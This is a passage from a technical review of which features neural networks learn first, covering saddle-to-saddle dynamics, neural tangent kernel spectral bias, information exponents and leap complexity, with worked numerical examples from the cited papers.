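Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the network then visits saddles of increasing rank until it fits the data. Consistent with this, a network with four weight matrices showed three plateaus while learning a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. The conjecture is hard to prove for two reasons. The random start ensures that the weights leave the origin in a typical direction, but nothing guarantees that they approach the next saddle in a typical direction. In deeper networks, the loss also has a more complicated shape around later saddles than around the origin.

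### A complete path, with a feature that comes and goes

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) proved what path training takes from start to finish in the diagonal networks of the previous section, where each input has its own pair of weights. In the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero, training jumps from saddle to saddle, and a short algorithm computes every saddle and the time of every jump.

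The algorithm keeps a running total of the negative loss gradient for each input's coefficient. A coefficient can change from zero to positive when its total reaches +1, or from zero to negative when its total reaches −1. The network then jumps to the best fit consistent with these signs, and the totals continue from where they were.

Pesme and Flammarion illustrate this with two inputs, which in slightly rescaled form have variances 1 and 0.1 and a covariance of 0.2. The target is −0.2x₁ + 2x₂. With times in units of ln(1/α), the algorithm gives the following plateaus:

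| Plateau ends at | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 6.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 23.3 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.012 |
| never | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The covariance with the target is 0.2 for x₁ and 0.16 for x₂, so the network learns x₁ first. It uses x₁ with the wrong sign, because x₁ rises with the target only through its correlation with x₂. When the network starts using x₂, it drops x₁ completely, and it relearns x₁ with the correct sign only much later. x₁ behaves like a proxy that the network learns early and then drops, even though the data don't change. A list of features in order of first use would not show that the network dropped x₁ or that the sign changed.

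Such reversals occur only when the inputs are correlated. Pesme and Flammarion show that if the inputs are close enough to uncorrelated and the true coefficients are few and well separated, the network adds one input at a time and drops none. Each input switches on at a time of roughly 1 divided by the size of its coefficient.

The result also rules out the popular shortcut of predicting the path by following the direction of steepest downward curvature from each saddle to the next, because the next saddle depends on the history of training, through the running totals, as well as on the current saddle. The theorem doesn't state how small the starting weights must be, and in experiments the match to the limit worsened quickly after each saddle.

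### Predicting the drops in other two-layer networks

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that approximates training in a wider range of two-layer networks. The procedure divides the hidden units into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones. During a plateau, each dormant unit turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error, a correlation called its utility. A unit becomes active once its accumulated utility reaches a threshold set by its starting size. The active units then minimize the loss together, which produces the drop, and the new error determines the utilities during the next plateau. Active units can also become dormant again.

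The procedure predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss. For a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and modes at s = 3 and s = 1, it predicts that the loss falls from 5 to 0.5 at time ln(1/α)/3, then to 0 at time ln(1/α). This agrees with the exact solution for small initial weights.

Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure matches gradient flow in diagonal networks, where it reduces to Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm as the starting weights shrink to zero. They conjecture the same match for fully connected linear networks. Their simulations support this, including some in which the input correlations and the input-output correlations have different directions.

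Their derivation for these networks assumes that each stage ends at the best possible solution of its rank, which isn't always true. Suppose input A has variance 4 and determines one output with a coefficient of 1, while an uncorrelated input B has variance 0.25 and determines another output with a coefficient of 5. The singular values are 4 and 1.25, so the network learns A first. But learning A reduces the loss by 2, and learning B would reduce it by 3.125. A network that starts from small weights therefore pauses at a rank-one solution that isn't the best available.

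The procedure also applies to some nonlinear tasks. Kunin and colleagues trained a quadratic network to add numbers modulo 20, as on a clock face with 20 hours. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of a template made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves from strongest to weakest. Their lower bound on the time before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so for dormant units of a given size, halving the strength multiplies the bound by eight. In linear attention, the procedure predicts that heads learn the principal components of the inputs, the directions of greatest variance, from largest to smallest. Both timing bounds assume that units align with their direction instantly, and the modular addition analysis also allows a whole group of units to activate at once.

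Kunin and colleagues say the main limitation is the restriction to two layers. They also note that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps, though many small steps could add up to a smooth curve.

### Deep ReLU networks

The theory is much less complete for deep networks with ReLU units. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyzes only the escape from the first saddle, at the origin. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the standard method of approximating the loss by a polynomial doesn't work there. The analysis instead uses the fact that multiplying all the weights of an L-layer network by a positive λ multiplies its output by λ^L.

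Along the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers of a deep ReLU network are provably close to rank one, and their ReLU units behave almost linearly. The early layers can be more complicated. On one constructed dataset, the first weight matrix has rank two and all later ones have rank one, whereas in a deep linear network every layer has rank one during the first escape. A deep ReLU network may therefore combine several input directions in its early layers, even while everything it has learned passes along a single direction in the later layers.

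Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then adds such channels one at a time. Their theorem doesn't cover those later stages, and it applies to the fastest escape direction, while a random start may lead to a slower one. The theorem also constrains only deep layers. It limits how much of the sum of a layer's squared singular values can come from all but the largest, but this limit is below 100% only for layers numbered above 81c², where c depends on the data and the escape speed. If c were 1, the theorem would constrain the rank only from layer 82 onwards.

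## What is learned first when a network's features barely change?

The plateaus described in the previous section mostly appear when a network starts from small weights. In the lazy regime, where the features stay nearly fixed, the learning order depends on a single matrix that researchers can calculate before training.

### One decay rate per eigenvector

Suppose a network makes an error on one training example, x′. A gradient step moves each weight in proportion to that error and to how strongly the weight affects the output at x′. This also changes the output at every other input x. To first order, the change is the learning rate times the error times

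K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w)

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all the weights w. This function is the neural tangent kernel, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced. It is large when the same weights matter for both inputs, so that correcting one output also shifts the other. With suitably scaled weights, the kernel changes less during training the wider the network is, and in the limit of infinite width it stays constant.

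Let r be the list of errors on all the training examples, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. Under gradient flow, the corrections from all the examples add up, which gives

dr/dt = −Kr

where K is now the table of kernel values for every pair of training examples. This has the same form as linear regression, so each eigenvector of K is a mode that the network learns independently. If c is the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then

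c(t) = c(0) exp(−λt)

An example with two training inputs shows how the eigenvalues set the speed of learning. Suppose the kernel is 1 between each input and itself and 0.8 between the two. The eigenvectors correspond to the average of the two errors, with eigenvalue 1.8, and their difference, with eigenvalue 0.2. The network removes 90% of the error by t = 1.3 if both labels are +1, but takes until t = 11.5 if one is +1 and the other is −1. A lazy network therefore learns quickly to give similar inputs the same output, and slowly to give them different ones.

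Because real training takes discrete steps, the learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue to keep training stable, as Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) point out in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. A mode therefore needs a number of steps roughly equal to the largest eigenvalue divided by its own, so only the ratios between eigenvalues matter. At time t, the network has learned roughly the modes whose eigenvalues lie above a cutoff that falls as 1/t. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) applies the same reasoning to kernel versions of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. If the eigenvalues fall into two well-separated groups, the model learns the corresponding modes at well-separated times.

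### A smooth wave and a rapid one

The eigenvalues often fall steeply as the modes' frequency increases. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) derives an explicit kernel for inputs between 0 and 1 and finds that its jth eigenvalue shrinks as 1/j⁴. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) explains that if the eigenvalue at frequency k falls as 1/k^α, the time needed to learn that frequency to a given relative accuracy grows as k^α.

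For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the target is sin x + sin 5x. Suppose also that both waves are eigenvectors and their eigenvalues fall with the fourth power of frequency, so they are 1 and 1/625.

| Time t | Smooth wave left to learn | Rapid wave left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| 100 | <0.01% | 85.2% |
| 1,000 | <0.01% | 20.2% |

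By t = 5 the network has almost finished learning the smooth wave but has learned less than 1% of the rapid one, which doesn't reach 90% until about t = 1,440. The loss falls to 49% of its starting value by t = 5 and only to 47% by t = 20. The loss curve keeps getting flatter after that, whereas a network leaving a saddle would learn faster, so this apparent plateau is not caused by a saddle.

### What the labels change

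If the smooth wave is ten times smaller, so that the target is 0.1 sin x + sin 5x, the percentages in the table stay exactly the same. As in linear regression, the labels determine how much there is to learn in each mode but not how fast the network learns it. A wave's size has only a weak effect on when its error falls below a fixed absolute level. A wave ten times larger reaches that level 2.3/λ later.

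In a deep linear network, the labels also affect how fast the network learns each feature. Suppose the same two waves enter a two-layer linear network as separate inputs of variance 1, and each determines its own output. The coefficients, which are also the singular values, are 0.1 for the smooth wave and 1 for the rapid one. If both waves start at a strength of 0.001, the network half-learns the rapid wave at t = 3.5 and the smooth one at t = 23, so the order reverses.

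To get a lazy network to learn the intended feature early, a designer would have to change the kernel, for example through the architecture, the scaling of the inputs or the choice of training examples. Strengthening the feature's link to the labels would not make the network learn it faster.

### Experiments with waves and spheres

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, ran a similar test with varying amplitudes and gave spectral bias its name. They trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the waves from low to high frequency, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest.

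The experiment measured each wave as a fraction of its target amplitude, so the result fits the kernel account well. However, these networks were probably not strictly lazy, since the size of their weight matrices grew as they fitted the higher frequencies.

The same group looked for the bias in images of handwritten digits by adding a wave to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise reduced the network's accuracy on the clean labels. With high-frequency noise, the error on the clean labels first fell and then rose. To see why, they split the network's output into the eigenfunctions of a standard kernel, which play the role of frequencies for images. The network fitted the true labels by about step 200 and then learned the noise.

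Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of the kernel account for two-layer ReLU networks of finite width. Given enough training examples and hidden units, the error along the leading eigenvectors shrinks at least as fast as (1 − λ)^T over T steps, up to a constant factor and a small remainder, where λ is the smallest of those eigenvectors' eigenvalues. The theorem holds for any labels and covers networks too narrow to fit the data completely, which can still learn the modes with large eigenvalues.

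They then worked out the eigenvalues for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, and their degree k plays the role of frequency. For inputs with d + 1 coordinates and even k, the theorem gives a lower bound on the eigenvalue of order

max(k^(−d−1), d^(−k+1))

This bound seems too large by a factor of about d, because the kernel's eigenvalues, counted with their multiplicities, must add up to 1.5. The ratios between degrees are more reliable. With ten coordinates, the bound falls 81-fold between degree 2 and degree 4. Calculating the eigenvalues directly from the kernel gives about 0.075, 0.0057 and 0.00006 for degrees 1, 2 and 4, so degree 2 should take about 13 times as long to learn as degree 1, and degree 4 about 100 times as long as degree 2.

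A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms never learns components of odd degree above 1, because their eigenvalues are zero. Each ReLU unit computes z/2 + |z|/2, so the network can only produce a linear function plus an even one.

Cao and colleagues tested the predicted order by training a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 examples with ten coordinates each. The targets combined components of degrees 1, 2 and 4, and the network learned them in the predicted order, even when the higher degrees had larger coefficients. It also learned lower degrees first with three non-uniform input distributions, for which spherical harmonics are no longer the exact eigenfunctions.

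### Low frequency first is not a law

For kernel eigenfunctions to be ordinary sine waves, the kernel must depend only on the difference between two inputs, and the inputs must be uniformly distributed (*Spectral methods*, 2026). Even then, low frequencies are learned first only if their eigenvalues are the largest, which depends on the network.

Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, changed the order in which a network learns features by changing its activation function. They analyzed a one-dimensional network in which only the output weights train. With n ReLU units, the largest eigenvalue is about n⁴ times the smallest, and the largest eigenvalues belong to smooth functions. If the units instead use a Hat function, a triangular bump of suitable width, the ratio stays bounded as n grows.

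They then trained every weight in networks with 8,000 hidden units on sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. The ReLU and tanh networks learned low frequencies first, while the Hat network did not. But the Hat network's starting weights were eight times larger, so the activation function may not explain the whole difference.

Combette and colleagues show how the data can lead a network to learn another frequency first. They analyze networks as width and then depth go to infinity, with initial weights at a critical scale where differences between inputs survive through all the layers. Their result covers smooth units such as tanh and sine, but not ReLU. In this limit, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for each pair of inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this is close to the correlation between the inputs themselves. The network therefore learns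 the main directions of variation in its dataset first, whether or not they are smooth.

Their example passes a single number x through a fixed layer of random sine waves before it reaches the network. If the waves' frequencies are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the eigenvalue for frequency ω is proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²)

With μ = 0 and σ = 2, the eigenvalue for sin x is about 20 times that for sin 5x. Moving the mean to μ = 5, with the same target and trainable network, makes the eigenvalue for sin 5x about 7 times that for sin x, so the network now learns sin 5x first. This reversal is a calculation, but Combette and colleagues also compared the kernel with the output correlations in finite sine networks. With orthogonal starting weights, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors agreed almost perfectly.

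Engineers already use such input layers to speed up the learning of high frequencies. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* notes that the method works when engineers know the relevant frequency range in advance. More training data cannot speed up the learning of modes whose eigenvalues are effectively zero.

The preference for smooth functions can also influence which solution a network ends up with when several fit the data. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, trained small networks to reconstruct functions from theoretical physics. Each network had to satisfy a symmetry equation and match the function's behaviour near one end of its range and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, yet the networks came within a few percent of the physically correct ones. Ghosh and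 colleagues attribute this to spectral bias combined with the unusual smoothness of the correct functions. If the correct function had been jagged, the same bias would presumably have led the networks to a wrong answer that met every training condition.

### Predicting the eigenvalues from raw data

Spheres and circles are convenient because their eigenfunctions are known. For real datasets, researchers usually compute the kernel for every pair of examples and find the eigenvectors numerically. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that avoids this computation for kernels that don't change when all the inputs are rotated together, such as the neural tangent kernels of infinitely wide, fully connected networks.

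They start from the principal directions of the data, which are uncorrelated with each other. Let γ₁, γ₂ and so on be the variances along these directions. The proposed eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to normally distributed data. A polynomial with power a₁ in the first direction, a₂ in the second and so on has the predicted eigenvalue

λ = c × γ₁^a₁ × γ₂^a₂ × …

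where c depends on the kernel and on the polynomial's total degree. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, c is proportional to 1/σ² for degree 1 and 1/σ⁴ for degree 2.

Suppose σ = 4 and the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Apart from a common factor, the eigenvalues are 0.0625 for a linear pattern in the first direction, 0.0039 for a quadratic pattern in the first direction, and 0.0006 for a linear pattern in the second. A lazy learner with this kernel learns the quadratic pattern in the high-variance direction about six times faster than the linear pattern in the low-variance one, so a forecast based on mathematical simplicity alone would get their order wrong.

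Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for normally distributed data in two limiting cases, one of which is a very wide Gaussian kernel. For real data it is a conjecture, which they tested on the image collections CIFAR-5m (synthetic pictures of animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet-32 (shrunken photographs). The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched those computed numerically. They also used the formula to predict how the test error of kernel regression falls with more training examples, on tasks such as telling vehicles from animals or even digits from odd ones. For polynomial targets, they predicted how many examples are needed to reach an error of 0.5, including the constant factors.

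These tests varied the amount of data rather than training time, although modes with larger eigenvalues are learned earlier in both cases. Karkada and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on individual polynomials. In the lazy regime, training time was inversely proportional to the predicted eigenvalue, as the exponential formula implies. In networks that changed their features, training time scaled as a different power of the eigenvalue.

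The formula fails when the kernel is too narrow compared with the spread of the data. For ReLU networks, the data must also vary in many directions, and some of the image experiments required partial whitening and rescaling each image vector to the same length. The formula matched the results less well on the simpler MNIST digits, and even less well on a table of mushroom characteristics, because these data are further from a normal distribution.

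Computing the eigenvalues requires only the covariance of the inputs, but predicting the error on a real task also requires labels. Karkada and colleagues used 80,000 labelled examples to estimate how much of each target lay in each polynomial. The polynomials are combinations of pixel values, so an object such as the cleaning robot's rug would probably be spread over many of them. The error in recognizing the rug would then be a mixture of fast and slow decays, and forecasting how long the network takes to learn it would require labelled examples of rugs.

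## What is learned first when the target is not linear?

Suppose the inputs are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and compare the targets x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The product x₁x₂x₃ has no correlation with any single input, so its input-output correlation matrix is zero and the theory of deep linear networks has no modes to rank. The two targets are about equally hard for kernel models. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves that any method with fixed features needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either one, where d is the total number of inputs. A network that learns features can fit the longer target with about d examples, but that is too few for it to fit the product alone.

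The difference comes from how strongly each part of the target affects the gradient, both at the random starting weights and after the network has learned other parts. The two targets have the same degree and the same three relevant inputs, so neither property explains it.

### The information exponent

The simplest nonlinear targets depend only on z, the input's component along a single hidden direction. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and a single neuron has to find this direction. The overlap m between the neuron's weight vector and the hidden direction is 1 when they match and about 1/√d at a random start in d dimensions, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000.

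*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defines the information exponent k as the lowest power of m that appears in the loss near m = 0. The gradient towards the hidden direction is then proportional to m^(k−1), so a large k means a very weak signal at the start.

| Target | Information exponent | Starting gradient, d = 10,000 | Examples needed |
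|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | d = 10,000 |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 0.02 | d ln d ≈ 92,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 0.0003 | d² = 100 million |

The gradients are for a neuron with the same nonlinearity as the target, with both scaled to variance 1. The example counts leave out constants and some logarithmic factors.

The exponent can be lower than the polynomial's degree. The target z³ has a covariance of 3 with z, so its exponent is 1. Subtracting 3z removes this covariance and raises the exponent to 3.

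These results are for online training, in which each step uses one new example. The noise from a single example is large compared with such a weak gradient, so the steps must be small enough for the noise to average out. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that when k is 2 or more, nearly all the examples are used to find the direction roughly, and about d more are enough after that.

If a target has parts of several degrees, learning the lower ones can help with the higher ones. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, 2024) studies wide networks whose output weights learn much faster than their input weights. In what the paper calls the canonical learning order, the network fits the linear part of the target, then the quadratic part, then the cubic part, with plateaus in between. If the input weights learn at ε = 10⁻⁶ times the speed of the output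 weights, the network learns the quadratic part at a time proportional to ε^(1/4) ≈ 0.03 and the cubic part at a time proportional to ε^(1/6) = 0.1. These times don't depend on the input dimension d, because learning the linear part has already turned the neurons towards the hidden direction. The paper proves this order in special cases and supports it elsewhere with heuristic arguments and simulations. The order fails for targets that lack the lower-degree parts, such as z³ − 3z.

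### Leap complexity

When a target has several hidden variables, its difficulty depends on how many new ones the network must find at once. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures this with a number called the leap. For coin-flip inputs, the target can be written as a sum of products. When these products are put in order, each may add variables that the earlier ones did not contain. The leap is the largest number of variables that any one product adds, in the order that makes this number smallest.

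The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is called a staircase because it adds one variable at a time, so its leap is 1. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone adds three at once and has a leap of 3. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms add one, two and four variables, so the leap is 4. For normally distributed inputs, each new variable counts as many times as its degree. The leap of z³ − 3z is therefore 3, the same as its information exponent.

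*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) applies this to a target that is the sum of two ReLU units with different weight directions. The direction halfway between them has a leap of 1, and the direction that separates them has a leap of 2. A network trained on this target first learns what the two units have in common and only later learns how they differ.

### Why the staircase is easier

We can see the effect in the gradient of one hidden neuron with small weights w₁, w₂ and so on. While the network's output is near zero, weight wᵢ changes at a rate proportional to the average of y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x), where y is the target and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Expand σ′ for small weights and, for simplicity, set all the constants to 1. For the target x₁x₂x₃, this gives

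dw₁/dt ≈ w₂w₃

and matching equations for the other two weights. With d = 10,000 and starting weights of 0.01, each rate is only 0.0001. If the three weights are equal, this is the equation dv/dt = v² from the discussion of plateaus, and they become large only at about t = 100.

For the staircase, the largest terms are

dw₁/dt ≈ 1

dw₂/dt ≈ w₁

dw₃/dt ≈ w₁w₂

Starting from zero, w₁ grows as t, w₂ as t²/2 and w₃ as t⁴/8. At t = 0.2 they are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.0002, and at t = 0.5 they are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008. The term x₁x₂ contributes almost nothing to the gradient until w₁ has grown, and x₁x₂x₃ contributes almost nothing until both w₁ and w₂ have.

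The 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues conjectures that online training needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, with a minimum of about d. For d = 10,000, that is about 10,000 steps for the staircase and 100 million for x₁x₂x₃ alone, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The 2022 paper had already proved that wide two-layer networks can learn a target from about d examples only if its leap is 1, and that a leap of 1 is enough except for targets with specially balanced coefficients.

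For larger leaps, the proof covers two-layer networks that train one layer at a time on a restricted class of targets with normally distributed inputs. It shows that training moves from saddle to saddle only when each leap is larger than the one before. Abbe and colleagues ran a simulation closer to normal practice, training both layers of a 300-unit network with 100 inputs together. The target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each containing the previous one. The network learned the products in that order, with plateaus in between.

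All these results assume that the inputs have equal variances. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) allows unequal variances by replacing the network with a few equations, one for the strength of each relevant input and one for each term of the target. In these equations, quartering an input's variance roughly doubles the time needed to learn a linear function of it, whereas in a kernel model it would quadruple that time. When two-layer networks were trained on staircases of up to three terms, their loss dropped at roughly the predicted times. However, the equations are not rigorously derived, and they treat all hidden units as interchangeable. Their predictions are worse for targets on which units specialize strongly.

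### Reused examples and too few examples

Most training uses the same data more than once, and this can change which features are hard to learn. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a neuron with 5,000 inputs on z³ − 3z, using batches of 15,000 examples. With a fresh batch at every step, the neuron learned nothing about the hidden direction. When they reused one batch, it clearly overlapped with that direction after two steps.

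After the first step, the neuron's response to each example depends partly on that example's label, so a second step on the same examples acts like a step on transformed labels. For y = z³ − 3z, the covariance between y and z is zero, but the covariance between y³ and z is 324. Reusing examples doesn't help with even targets, which have the same value at z and −z, because any transformation of them is also even. It shouldn't help with x₁x₂x₃ either, since this label is always +1 or −1 and any transformation only shifts or rescales it.

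The result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues about how many examples a network needs when it reuses them. The leap is thus a guide to one-pass training, and may overstate a feature's difficulty when a network sees the same examples repeatedly. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a measure that allows for transformed labels and is never larger than the original leap.

A fixed dataset can also be too small for a network to find a feature. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, divide the hidden directions into easy ones, which a network can learn in a few steps on reused data, and hard ones. If swapping two hidden variables never changes the target, their sum is typically an easy direction and their difference a hard one. They prove that, as d grows, a two-layer network learns nothing about the hard directions in any fixed number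 of steps. The network reaches a region where the gradient is small, and can then move in a hard direction only if the loss curves downwards along it, which happens only when there are enough examples relative to d.

For the target z² and a single neuron, the calculated threshold is about 6 examples per input, and simulations agreed well. A specialized algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per input. With 1,000 inputs, the neuron would need about 6,000 examples and the algorithm about 500. The threshold also depends on the activation function, the loss, the starting weights and the learning rate.

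Above the threshold, the neuron may still memorize the training data first. In a run with 17.5 examples per input, the training loss fell early while the test loss hardly moved, and the gap closed only later, when the neuron found the hidden direction. This delayed generalization is called grokking, and the delay grows as the amount of data falls toward the threshold. Montanari and Wang's calculation of when the curvature appears is rigorous, but their claim that gradient descent then follows that curvature rests on a heuristic argument and simulations. A forecast of learning order should state the amount of data, because a feature that a network learns second from a large dataset may never be learned from a small one.

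### Replacing training with eigenvectors

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for predicting which features each layer of a deep network learns. The procedure replaces training with one eigendecomposition per layer. It builds a matrix with an entry for every pair of inputs to the layer, which is the product of the two inputs and the label, averaged over the training data. It keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, along with the direction that has the strongest linear correlation with the label. It then passes these features through a random nonlinear layer, whose outputs become the next layer's inputs. A linear readout after the last layer produces the answer.

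For example, suppose the inputs are coin flips of ±1 and the target is x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃x₄. The matrix has entries of 1 for the pair x₁, x₂, entries of 0.5 for the pair x₃, x₄, and zeros elsewhere. Its nonzero eigenvalues are ±1 and ±0.5, so the procedure picks x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ before x₃ + x₄ and x₃ − x₄. The nonlinear layer can then produce squares such as (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂, and the next layer can fit the target with a linear function of these squares.

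The procedure also predicts how much data each feature needs. With n examples, sampling noise creates spurious eigenvalues of size about √(d/n), and a real feature's eigenvalue has to exceed them. The features for x₃x₄ have half the eigenvalue of those for x₁x₂, so they need about four times as many examples. For real data, Dandi and colleagues replace d with an effective dimension estimated from the data.

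Dandi and colleagues prove a link between their procedure and gradient descent only for networks trained one layer at a time, with a smooth activation function and a fixed readout. Each later layer must also start with vanishingly small weights relative to the layer before it. The proof holds only for a short initial period, in which the eigenvector term changes weights of starting size α by an amount of order α². If α is 0.01, that is about 1% of their starting size, far too little for the leading eigenvectors to dominate, so the theorem does not justify keeping only those eigenvectors. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that the procedure can stand in for ordinary deep training.

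A test on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles compared the procedure's features with the main directions in a four-layer network. When the layers were trained one after another, the overlap in each layer rose while that layer was training. When all layers were trained together, these clean steps disappeared. The noise formula was also used to predict how many images each eigenvector needs to settle, and the eigenvectors settled near those numbers. That supports the formula, but the eigenvectors came from the procedure itself, not from a network trained by gradient descent.

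The procedure also has trouble with the full staircase, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The averages in the first layer contain signal about x₁ and x₂ but none about x₃, and later layers can't recover an input that the first layer has discarded. Gradient descent can find x₃ because the first layer keeps changing after it has found x₁ and x₂. Dandi and colleagues suggest a version with repeated passes as future work.

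### Many features and a smooth error curve

*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a related model with many features to learn. Each hidden feature is a polynomial of degree q in the inputs, and the target depends on a weighted sum of the features' squares. A layer-by-layer eigenvector method recovers a feature of strength a once it has about d^q/a² examples, so it finds the strongest features first. A fixed kernel would need on the order of d^(2q) examples.

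Suppose the strengths are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The second feature then needs 4 times as many examples as the first, and the tenth needs 100 times as many. The remaining error is roughly the sum of the squared strengths of the features not yet learned, so quadrupling the data doubles the number of features learned and roughly halves the error. Although each feature is learned abruptly, the total error therefore follows a smooth power law, like the scaling laws that relate the error of large models to the amount of training data.

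The proofs assume normally distributed inputs and a method designed around the target's hierarchy. They give the order in which features appear as the dataset grows, which may not match the order within one training run.

### Easy parts as stepping stones

In a staircase, the network learns the simple term first, which makes the harder terms learnable. Abbe and colleagues compare this to a curriculum. Learning a product of six variables takes about d⁵ online steps, where d is the number of inputs. If the target also contains the product of three of those variables, the leap falls from 6 to 3 and the number of steps falls to about d². With 100 inputs, the number of steps falls from about 10 billion to about 10,000. In a related result, *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that deep residual networks trained one layer at a time can learn a hierarchy of labels, even though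 neither the architecture nor the training method contains information about it.

Early reliance on a simple feature is therefore weak evidence that a network won't learn more complex ones. Removing simple features can even slow the learning of complex ones. Without x₁ and x₁x₂ in the staircase, learning x₁x₂x₃ would take about d² steps instead of d.

But an easy term helps only if it shares variables with the harder one. In x₁ + x₂x₃x₄, learning x₁ doesn't help the network find the other three inputs, so the leap is still 3. The network must also have some error left after it learns the easy term. If x₁ alone predicted every training label, as the rug does for the cleaning robot, no error would remain.

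## Does the predicted order survive when features change or the optimizer does?

The lazy and rich theories can predict opposite learning orders for the same two features. For example, two uncorrelated inputs might each determine a separate output. Input A has variance 4 and a coefficient of 0.1, and input B has variance 1 and a coefficient of 2. A varies more than B but accounts for only 1% of the total variation in the outputs.

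A lazy linear network learns features at rates proportional to the input variances. In one-layer regression, the simplest case, it half-learns A at t = 0.17 and B at t = 0.69. In a two-layer linear network with small, balanced starting weights, the rates depend instead on the covariances between inputs and outputs, which are 0.4 for A and 2 for B. If both coefficients start at 0.001, this network half-learns B at t = 1.9 and A at t = 5.7. A diagonal network that predicts the single target 0.1x_A + 2x_B follows the same two-layer equations, so the order differs from the lazy network's even with a single output.

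If the two coefficients were equal, the covariances would be proportional to the variances and both theories would predict the same order. A lazy ranking is therefore most likely to hold under feature learning when the features contribute about equally to the labels.

### Between lazy and rich

Domine and colleagues solve two-layer linear networks for the whole range between the two regimes. They vary the relative scale λ, which is the amount by which the squared weights of the second layer exceed those of the first. For a single mode with strengths a and b in the two layers, λ is the constant difference b² − a². Since (a² + b²)² = λ² + 4a²b², the mode's total strength u = ab follows

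du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) × (s − qu)

where s is the mode's singular value and q is the input variance along it. At λ = 0 this is the compound growth of the rich regime, and at large λ it approaches regression.

Domine and colleagues assume whitened inputs, so q = 1. The network then finishes learning each mode at a rate of 2√(s² + λ²/4). For a strong mode with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1, the rates are 6 and 2 at λ = 0, 6.3 and 2.8 at λ = 2, and 20.9 and 20.1 at λ = 20. The strong mode's rate is always higher, but the two are nearly equal by λ = 20.

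With unequal variances, the order can reverse along the way. For inputs A and B, again starting at 0.001, the equation gives these half-learning times:

| Relative scale λ | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.74 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.069 |

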